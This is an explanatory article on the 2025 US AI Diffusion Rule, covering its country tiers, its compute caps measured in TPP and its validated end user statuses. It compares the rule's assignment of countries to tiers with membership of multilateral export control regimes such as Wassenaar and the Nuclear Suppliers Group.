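# The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: Country Tiers Compared with Membership of Export Control Regimes

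## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and two ways of sorting countries

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation on exports of the advanced computer chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces such controls, issued the rule in 2025 but never enforced it. The rule's official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided the world's countries into three groups, commonly called Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, and capped the computing power that most countries could buy. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the rule might be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history".

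Export control regimes are an older way of deciding which countries to trust with sensitive goods. The members of a regime agree on common lists of such goods, and each licenses exports under its own law. One regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. States join a regime, whereas the United States assigned countries to Tier 1.

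### Licences and the agency that grants them

An export licence is a government document that permits one particular export transaction, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*. The federal guide *How to get an export license or permit* puts the share of American exports that need one at 5 percent. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the buyer and the destination, and the exporter has to work this out before shipping.

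BIS regulates dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These apply to goods that cross the American border and, as the International Trade Administration explains, to certain items abroad and certain activities of "US persons". An exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, finds why BIS controls it, and checks whether that reason triggers a licence requirement for the destination country. Controls for national security, missile technology, nuclear non-proliferation and chemical and biological weapons are multilateral, but the United States applies regional stability controls, under which BIS put its AI chip controls, unilaterally.

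Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review the applications. BIS must decide on them within 90 days or refer them to the President, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Disagreements between departments go up through a series of committees and can also reach the President.

The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the presumption reviewers start with. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them with enough justification and evidence. In case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption. Even under a presumption of approval, the exporter still has to apply and wait, and the US government learns who is buying which chips.

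That information matters because of diversion, which happens when a controlled item reaches a user or country for which it has no authorisation. The most obvious form is smuggling. A company can also buy through an affiliate in a country that faces no controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies had done so through foreign subsidiaries. If a Chinese company instead rents computing time in a data centre abroad, no chip changes hands, so this is not strictly diversion, but it still worried US officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025).

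### How US law reaches a chip made abroad

Advanced chip production depends on a small number of suppliers, including some in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to GAO. A control that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Dubai. The foreign direct product rule, part of the EAR, addresses this by applying US export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.

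The version for AI chips has two tests, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* as they stood in November 2024. The item must be a chip or computer of a listed type with the required link to American technology, and the seller must know that it is going to a covered destination or customer. For example, if a Taiwanese factory had used American-designed equipment to make such a chip, a sale to a company in the United Arab Emirates in 2024 would have met both tests, and the seller would have had to check whether it needed a licence. A sale of the same chip to a German company would have failed the destination test and not been covered, unless the company had a Chinese parent.

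BIS had used the foreign direct product rule against a single company in 2020, when it extended US controls to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule made the destination test worldwide. The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the tiers, but kept the worldwide test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without the foreign direct product rule, a US decision about which countries may have AI chips would apply to little more than shipments from the United States.

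### Measuring computing power

BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to define which chips count as advanced. TPP is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

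The strictest category of chip control covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density, which is its TPP relative to its area, is at least 5.92. The density test guards against manufacturers selling small, efficient chips that each stay under 4,800 TPP, which buyers could then install in larger numbers. An H100's TPP is more than three times the higher TPP threshold and almost ten times the lower one.

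BIS also set its limits on quantity in TPP, since a count of chips would treat a weak one and a strong one alike. Analysts usually translate these totals into H100 equivalents. The AI Diffusion Rule's standard cap for a Tier 2 country, for instance, was 790 million TPP over the years 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 = 50,000 H100 equivalents

The same figure appears in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The unit is convenient but crude, because TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. Nvidia's later H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, points out that the H200's larger and faster memory makes it better at running AI models. A country that filled its cap with H200s would therefore have had more capacity to run AI models than one that filled it with H100s.

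### From one country to about forty

Until 2022 the United States restricted chip technology mostly firm by firm. It put Chinese companies such as Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, anywhere in China, and reviewers applied a presumption of denial. BIS had concluded that China would use the chips to speed up military planning, improve weapons design and extend mass surveillance.

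The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has finished commenting. Companies complained about the lack of consultation. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire equipment and stockpile components. It also told a member of Congress that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that put American products at a disadvantage.

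Nvidia quickly adapted by designing two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, whose slower chip-to-chip links put them just under the 2022 thresholds. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test and added performance density, which brought both chips under export controls.

In the October 2023 revision, BIS also extended the licence requirement to three of its Country Groups, the lists in the EAR that determine which licence rules apply to a country. Group D:1 lists countries of national security concern, and Group D:4 lists countries of concern over missile technology. Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS follows the State Department's list. BIS left out any country also in Groups A:5 or A:6, which contain favoured partners. The change added 40 countries, according to *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing*,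 a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

Of these countries, the 22 under arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial, as did the Chinese territory of Macau. The others had a presumption of approval, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) justified the licence requirement by citing reports that countries of concern had used third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items. Everywhere else, exporters needed no licence for these chips unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a country under arms embargo. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since partly loosened the policy towards China by moving H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

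The 2023 rules relied on Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS had drawn up for other purposes, so a country's classification for missile technology could decide whether its companies needed a licence to equip a data centre. A presumption of approval did not guarantee a quick answer. The United Arab Emirates was one of the countries affected, and its largest AI company, G42, wanted Nvidia chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Washington granted some licences only after months of negotiation, in which G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. The Biden administration considered the deal a success, but officials did not want to repeat the process for every country and every large order, and they began to look for a standard system.

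The reasoning behind the controls also changed. The 2022 and 2023 rules were based on the idea that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in certain countries. For the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security considered the effects of large quantities going to any country, and concluded that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country with robust export controls. On that view, the scheme had to classify every country, not just list the suspect ones.

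### Assignment and membership

The tiers sort countries by assignment, in which a supplier state decides every country's status itself. BIS named two criteria for the most favoured group. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to offer an environment in which firms would use advanced AI to further the shared interests of the United States and its allies. American officials wrote and applied these criteria, after a review involving the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. Countries did not have to apply for their status and had no vote on it.

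A single government that assigns a country's status can also change it by amending its regulations. The United Arab Emirates, which the 2023 controls covered, no longer appears in any D group in the current list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

Sorting by membership starts with the state itself, which asks to join a group and accepts the duties that go with it. The other members then treat it as one of them. Its status rests on commitments it has made. A country's absence is harder to interpret, since the members may have turned it down or it may never have applied. Membership does not entitle a state to other members' goods, because each member still decides on its own export licences.

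American law already makes some use of regime membership. Groups A:1 to A:4 in the same BIS list are based on membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement and three other regimes, which cover missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies. BIS decides which members to include. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but BIS leaves it out of Group A:4. BIS also leaves Russia out of the groups for Wassenaar, missiles and nuclear supplies, and Malta and Ukraine out of the Wassenaar group.

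An export control regime works only if several governments agree to control the same goods. Assigning countries to tiers can work without that agreement as long as buyers have no other supplier. In early 2025, Biden administration officials believed this was true of AI chips, because China could not yet meet its own demand, let alone export in quantity. The Carnegie Endowment warned that the U.S. advantage might erode as Chinese production grew.

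BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out the tiers, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule was formally rescinded on 19 November 2026.

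## Who was in each tier and how the caps worked

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world. BIS also wrote exceptions and review policies that removed most of this burden for some buyers but not others, depending mainly on the buyer's tier.

### The three lists

Tier 1 consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The official list, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), has 19 names because it includes the United States.

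Tier 3 consisted of the countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) names Afghanistan, Belarus, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. CSIS also includes Myanmar, which brings the total to 23 embargoed countries, one more than in October 2023. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) also count 23 in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

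Every other country was in Tier 2. This tier included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen, as well as several NATO members such as Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states.

A company's tier depended on its ownership as well as its location. A company could buy freely in Germany only if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in Tier 1. The German subsidiary of an Indian company would have had to apply for a licence or a special status. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker controlled by the Chinese company Geely. Sweden was in Tier 1, but BIS would have treated Volvo as a Chinese buyer.

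### Why BIS drew the lines there

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the next generation of AI models to help people without expertise make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to support cyberattacks, military planning and mass surveillance. Training such a model took thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so BIS concluded that it could influence where the models appeared by controlling where large clusters of chips went, and that it could let small orders through.

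BIS also saw drawbacks to restricting sales. Firms abroad might find beneficial uses of AI that American firms would miss, but only with large quantities of chips. American developers might themselves need clusters overseas to keep their lead. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes BIS's rules, makes technological leadership part of national security and calls for controls that focus on core technologies. BIS therefore tried to keep the largest clusters in countries with a low risk of diversion or misuse, while letting everyone outside Tier 3 buy enough chips for less advanced work. It set the limits for approved companies in Tier 2 at cluster sizes about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

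BIS selected the Tier 1 countries using two criteria, safeguards against diversion and a suitable environment for AI firms. It did not explain how any listed country met them or why any other country did not. BIS used the same list of countries for chips and for trained models but described the suitable environment differently. For chips, it looked for firms that would use AI to advance security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States, while for trained models it looked for firms whose use of AI might bring significant economic benefits.

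Outside analysts had to infer the other reasons for countries' placement. CSIS suspected an unofficial test of whether a country's re-export controls and enforcement resembled those of the United States, which would explain why some loyal allies were left out of Tier 1. It thought that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in Tier 2 because they stood outside Western intelligence sharing, India because of its history of non-alignment, and Switzerland because of its neutrality. It attributed the placement of Southeast Asian and eastern European partners to the risk of diversion. Patel and colleagues took Singapore's place in Tier 2 as a sign of how much smuggling the US government believed was passing through it. These are reasonable guesses, but BIS confirmed none of them for any particular country.

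The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could store such weights anywhere except Tier 3 if the facility met security standards. The control covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. BIS exempted published weights, and also closed models that took fewer operations to train than a model as capable as the best published one, because there would be little reason to steal them. Customers abroad could still use the most advanced models over the internet.

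### Sales within Tier 1, and sales to Tier 3

A company in Tier 1 could buy any number of chips without a licence if it signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to a company from outside Tier 1, and not to rent such a company enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. One certificate covered all later shipments. The seller had to send BIS a copy only if the buyer's chips totalled 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The White House wrote in its summary of the rule that "no restrictions apply" to sales to the 18 countries, which was true of quantities but left out the certificate's conditions.

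BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for Tier 3 countries, including when their companies wanted chips elsewhere. Companies from Tier 3 countries could not apply for any of the special statuses.

### Small orders from Tier 2

Most Tier 2 buyers would have needed only the low-volume exception, which would have let any recipient outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a licence. Patel and colleagues put this at 1,699 H100s. The White House rounded it to 1,700 and said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were smaller. These chips would not have counted towards any national cap.

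BIS anticipated that a buyer might split a large order into small ones, so it measured the limit across all sellers and defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company. A firm's subsidiaries therefore shared a single allowance. The seller had to ship directly to the recipient, without a distributor, and could not use the exception for transfers within a country. The recipient certified that it was still under its limit, and the seller sent the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Sellers also had to tell BIS in advance about shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

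Patel and colleagues called the exception a loophole because many smugglers may already have been buying in small quantities. They conceded that smugglers would have left more of a paper trail. The exception loosened the controls for some countries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where buyers had needed a licence for even one data-centre chip since October 2023.

Two other exceptions covered cases where BIS saw little risk. Gaming chips powerful enough to meet the control thresholds could go to any Tier 2 country without a licence or a notification. Private companies could receive controlled chips to develop, manufacture or store them, as long as the finished products were for customers outside Tier 3. BIS did not count these chips towards the national caps, but the companies had to keep records of how many came in and went out.

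### The country allocation and its doubling

A Tier 2 buyer that wanted more than the low-volume exception allowed could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until the licences for that country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP, which Patel and colleagues put at 49,901 H100s. BIS would then switch to a "policy of denial", which Perkins Coie took to mean that it would refuse every further application.

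The allocation covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole. If buyers in a country used it up in 2025, they could license nothing more until 2028, and BIS had not set a figure for that year. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and a chip stopped counting once its owner lost, scrapped or resold it or moved it elsewhere. Each application had to include a purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year rather than the usual four. This made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation for chips it might never buy.

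Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, whatever its size, so India's unapproved buyers had to share 790 million TPP, the same amount as Malta's. BIS granted licences in the order companies applied, so CSIS expected governments to step in and decide which national projects should get the chips.

A government could get its country's allocation raised by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. According to the White House, a government that signed such an arrangement would align its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. The rule itself mentioned only the protection of chips, and it let American officials decide the size of the increase. Without an arrangement, a company that wanted more chips could tell BIS which officials in its own government to contact.

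BIS planned a second list, below the Tier 1 countries, for countries that had earned an increase. That list was empty in the version of 24 January 2025 and still empty on 28 July, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). By then, however, BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### National validated end users

A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved to receive controlled chips for its data centres without a licence for each shipment. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule split it into a national version for companies from Tier 1 or Tier 2 and a universal version for companies from Tier 1 only.

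National status allowed a company to build up a stock of chips in one country. The limit rose each quarter:

| Period | Limit per company, per country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
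| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The figures are running totals, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the following quarter. The company's chips did not count towards the country allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company called ABC, whose purchases under ordinary licences use up its host country's allocation until it gains national status and receives its own. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own limit, so the rule set no ceiling on a country's total.

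In return, a company had to meet many conditions. It could have no ties to military or intelligence organisations in Tier 3 countries, and it had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment made by companies from those countries. Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and have windowless server rooms. It had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that it could verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing their signals to nearby servers.

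The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) considered a Mumbai company that wanted data centres in Kenya and Israel. According to the firm, the company could apply for national status but would need a separate approval for each country, as well as an arrangement between its home government and Washington. BIS had written two versions of this last requirement. Its instructions for applicants said it might seek assurances from the government of the country where the data centre would be. Its list of conditions made an arrangement compulsory, and the wording pointed to the company's own government. The Mumbai company could not have told from the text whether it needed a signature from India, from Kenya and Israel, or from all three.

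### An order for 60,000 chips

Suppose that a company based in a Tier 2 country, with no validated status, wanted 60,000 H100s for a data centre at home. At about 15,800 TPP each, the order comes to roughly 950 million TPP:

60,000 × 15,800 = 948,000,000 TPP

This was about 158 million TPP more than the entire country allocation. Even if nobody else in the country had applied, BIS would have approved licences for about 50,000 chips and refused the remaining 10,000. The company could also have used the low-volume exception in each of the three years, but this would have brought the total only to about 55,000:

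49,901 + (3 × 1,699) = 54,998 H100s

It would then have waited until 2027 for the last of these chips and left no other company in the country able to license any.

If an arrangement between its government and Washington had doubled the allocation, the order would have fitted and left about 40,000 H100s for everyone else. National validated status would also have worked. The limit for the second quarter of 2025 was 949.5 million TPP, almost exactly the size of the order, and from the third quarter the company would have had plenty of room.

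The company could also have rented computing power from a foreign cloud provider with validated status, whose chips would not have counted towards the allocation. However, the provider would have needed permission from BIS to let the company train a model above the 10^26 threshold, and the company would have depended on a foreign supplier. CSIS thought such dependence was likely across Tier 2, because data-centre operators with loans to repay could not wait for BIS approval and would lease their buildings to American cloud companies.

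### Universal validated end users

Universal status was open only to companies from Tier 1. A single approval let a company install chips in any country outside Tier 3, with no fixed limit on the number of chips. BIS promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but did not set this deadline for national status. The company had to give 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data centre.

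BIS limited where the company could locate its computing power instead of setting a cap. At least 75 percent had to stay in Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent could be in any one Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States. These percentages were shares of the combined computing power of the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Companies from other Tier 1 countries did not have to keep any at home, so a Japanese cloud provider could have put all its chips in Australia.

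An American cloud company with one million H100 equivalents worldwide, for example, would have had to keep at least 750,000 of them in Tier 1, including at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries to use the full amount.

The company's 70,000 chips in a single Tier 2 country would have exceeded the 50,000 allocated to all of that country's unapproved buyers combined. The limit also rose with the company's total number of chips. Once the company reached 7 percent in one country, it could add 10,000 chips there by installing about 133,000 elsewhere.

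A Tier 1 company that wanted a very large site in one Tier 2 country could have sought national status there instead of universal status. It would then have faced the national limit, 320,000 H100s by 2027, rather than the percentage limits. But it would have had to apply separately for every other Tier 2 country where it planned a large data centre.

In January 2025 the 50 and 75 percent limits required little of the biggest American cloud companies. Patel and colleagues found that for the next few years all of them would have far more than half of their computing power in the United States and safely more than 75 percent in Tier 1. The 7 percent limit was tighter, and their data showed Microsoft close to it because of its plans in Malaysia and Oracle far over the limits. CSIS reached the same view of Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. But CSIS took much of its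 data from SemiAnalysis, so the two findings are not independent.

### A fixed cap and faster chips

Each generation of chips has more TPP per chip than the one before, so an allowance fixed in TPP buys fewer of them. CSIS worked out how many chips each allowance would buy of the H100, and of the B200 and GB300, which it expected to replace the H100 in 2025:

| Allowance | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
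| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 742 | 449 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | about 22,000 | about 13,200 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | about 320,000 | about 141,000 | 84,400 |

By these figures, a B200 has about 36,000 TPP and a GB300 about 60,000, compared with fewer than 16,000 for an H100. Patel and colleagues pointed out that one cloud company could use up a country's allocation with a single cluster of 13,000 GB300s, costing around $1 billion.

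By BIS's measure, 13,200 GB300s have as much computing power as 50,000 H100s, so CSIS's description of the caps as shrinking can mislead. The allocation would have fallen behind only relative to what other countries were buying. CSIS cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, and calculated from it that the allocation would equal about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027.

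BIS allowed for this growth by raising the limits for national validated end users eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but it did not raise the country allocation. In the first quarter of 2025, the allocation for a whole country was 790 million TPP, and the limit for one national validated end user was 633 million. By 2027 the company's limit was more than six times the country's. A government that wanted to keep up with the growth would have needed some of its companies to qualify for validated status.

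A government that put its entire allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have trained a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold where BIS's own controls on model weights began. Working on 16-bit numbers, the cluster could in theory perform that many operations in about 23 days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of a chip's theoretical speed, so the run would take more like two months. BIS had written that the allocation would support any model short of the frontier. That would be true only if the frontier moved well beyond 10^26 operations or the chips ended up with many separate buyers.

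### Malaysia's data centres

The allocation could fall far short of a country's plans, as in Malaysia. Companies there could previously buy AI chips without a licence unless they had a parent company from China or another Tier 3 country. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, reported that Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, and would be the third-largest in the world by 2026, after the United States and China. Patel and colleagues put the capacity under construction at about 3 gigawatts, roughly as much as Meta was using worldwide in early 2024. They thought only AI could explain so much capacity in one place.

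CSIS estimated that nearly half of the 2027 capacity, about 1.7 gigawatts, was designed for the most advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so Malaysia's full allocation of 50,000 H100s would have needed a little over 60 megawatts, less than 4 percent of that 1.7 gigawatts. Double the allocation would have needed less than 8 percent, and newer chips would have needed an even smaller share because they do more arithmetic per watt.

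Validated companies would have had to supply nearly all the rest. A national validated end user at its 2027 limit of 320,000 H100s would have used about 400 megawatts, so filling the 1.7 gigawatts would have taken about four of them. A likely candidate was the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, which had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build supercomputers and AI cloud services. American cloud companies could have supplied some of the capacity, but the two with large Malaysian plans were near or over the 7 percent limit.

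Some of the demand also came from China. According to CSIS, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was due to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. As a Tier 3 company, it would have faced a presumption of denial if it had tried to buy controlled chips for these data centers. It could still have rented computing power from a validated provider to run AI models, though not to train one above the 10^26 threshold. Patel and colleagues thought BIS had left this opening on purpose, so that Chinese companies would come to depend on American cloud providers, which Washington could later order to cut them off.

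CSIS ranked India second to Malaysia among the countries the rule would hit hardest. India had about 3 gigawatts of capacity planned and the same 790 million TPP allocation as Malaysia. More of India's capacity was for large American cloud companies, which could bring in chips under universal status, and CSIS expected this to soften the effect.

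## What membership of an export control regime involves

The members of an export control regime agree on what to control and tell one another about some of the sales they refuse. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, a regime does not limit how much a country's companies may buy.

### The four regimes

Four regimes cover most of the goods that governments treat as sensitive. They are informal arrangements, and no treaty stands behind any of them.

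| Regime | Began | Members | Goods covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear materials and equipment, and dual-use goods that could help to make a bomb |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 43, including the EU itself | Chemicals, biological agents and related equipment |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | 35 | Rockets, drones, and their parts and technology |
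| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional weapons and dual-use goods |

The oldest regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, was formed in response to India's test of a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers began meeting in London to agree on conditions for selling the technology, and the group published its first guidelines in 1978. These covered only goods made specially for nuclear use. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq imported dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, and in 1992 the members added a second list for dual-use goods.

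Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran prompted the creation of the Australia Group, which aligns its members' controls on chemicals and biological agents. The G7 countries founded the MTCR to restrict missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 1992 extended its purpose to missiles that could deliver chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest controls apply to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, according to the MTCR.

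Wassenaar has a wider scope. Its secretariat, in a chapter of the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, counts 22 categories of military equipment on one list and more than 1,000 dual-use items, including electronics and computers, on the other. AI chips would belong on the dual-use list, but no regime had agreed to the American thresholds of 2022 and 2023.

Wassenaar replaced a much stricter body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). COCOM's 17 members were the Cold War NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, and they used it to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to one of those countries. COCOM lost its main target when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia wanted Western technology, and Western governments wanted Russia to restrain its arms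 exports. The members agreed in 1993 to end COCOM, and it closed in March 1994. Russia, Poland, Hungary and other former targets were founding members of Wassenaar.

Any member of COCOM could block another member's sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM, lets any member block a new entry on the common list but gives members no power over what others sell.

### Getting in

A government that wants to join a regime applies, and the existing members assess it mainly as a supplier. For Wassenaar, they consider whether the country makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it already uses the Wassenaar lists in its own controls, whether it adheres to the non-proliferation treaties and regimes, and whether its export controls are fully effective. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* lists similar factors and adds membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty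 or an equivalent agreement. The MTCR's *Membership* says that members also send a team from four of their governments to the applicant's capital.

BIS used two criteria for Tier 1, measures against diversion and a suitable environment for AI firms. The criteria for membership of an export control regime overlap only with the first.

An applicant that satisfies every criterion still needs the consent of every member. Nine EU countries, including Romania, Slovakia and the three Baltic states, are still candidates for the MTCR. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, calls this a "longstanding blockage" but does not say who is responsible. Weak export controls are an unlikely explanation, because EU law already applies the MTCR's list and guidelines in all nine. Montenegro's government believes that the country meets all the conditions for Wassenaar and that Russia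 is obstructing new members, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). India has failed to get into the Nuclear Suppliers Group despite American support. The group last admitted a member in 2013, when Serbia joined, and the MTCR last did so in 2016, when India joined.

A government can follow a regime's rules without being a member, so absence from a regime is weak evidence about a country's export controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime encourages every country to apply its guidelines, and it lists Kazakhstan among the non-members that have committed to do so. Taiwan, which belongs to none of the four regimes, copies their control lists into its own.

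### From the common list to a licence decision

Members promise to put the common list into national law. The promise is political, and the MTCR has no procedure for checking whether a member keeps it. If one member doubts that another is keeping it, the two governments discuss the matter.

Putting changes to the list into law can take almost a year. Wassenaar's members agreed on changes in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. The European Commission adopted the corresponding EU list on 14 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and the list took effect on 20 November.

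Control lists cannot cover everything, so members also have catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or learns that it is meant for a weapons programme. The MTCR has required these since 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted them in 2004. The scope of these controls varies by country. EU law, for example, lets each member state extend the requirement to exporters who only suspect such a use. Ireland, Italy and Sweden have done this, but Germany, France and the Netherlands have not, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

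Each member government decides on its own exporters' licence applications. The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on them, and Wassenaar leaves each decision to the exporting state's discretion. Common guidelines can still narrow that discretion. MTCR members are supposed to apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of the largest missiles and drones, whatever their purpose, and may never export the factories that make them. For goods made specially for nuclear use, the importing government, whether or not it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, must give formal assurances of peaceful use and promise not to pass the goods to a third country without consent.

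### Refusals, and the rule against undercutting

If one member refuses a sale and another then makes it, the first has lost business without keeping the goods from the buyer. Regimes address this by having members tell one another about refusals, but they differ in what happens after a member reports one.

Suppose a German company wants to sell frequency converters to a firm in a country outside all the regimes. Such converters run industrial motors and uranium-enrichment centrifuges, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists them. German officials suspect the buyer, refuse the licence and notify the group. The buyer then approaches a Japanese manufacturer. Before approving the sale, Japan has to consult Germany, which can explain its suspicions. This is the "no-undercut" policy, which also applies in the MTCR and the Australia Group, according to BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs*. It covers the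 same or similar items for the same end user. It does not cover refusals of unlisted goods under catch-all controls, although many governments consider those anyway.

According to the regimes' own accounts, the no-undercut rule only requires members to consult one another. If Germany had refused a licence, for example, Japan could consult Germany, disagree and grant a licence for the same sale. The Arms Control Association describes the rule more strongly, as an expectation that members will refrain from sales that others have refused.

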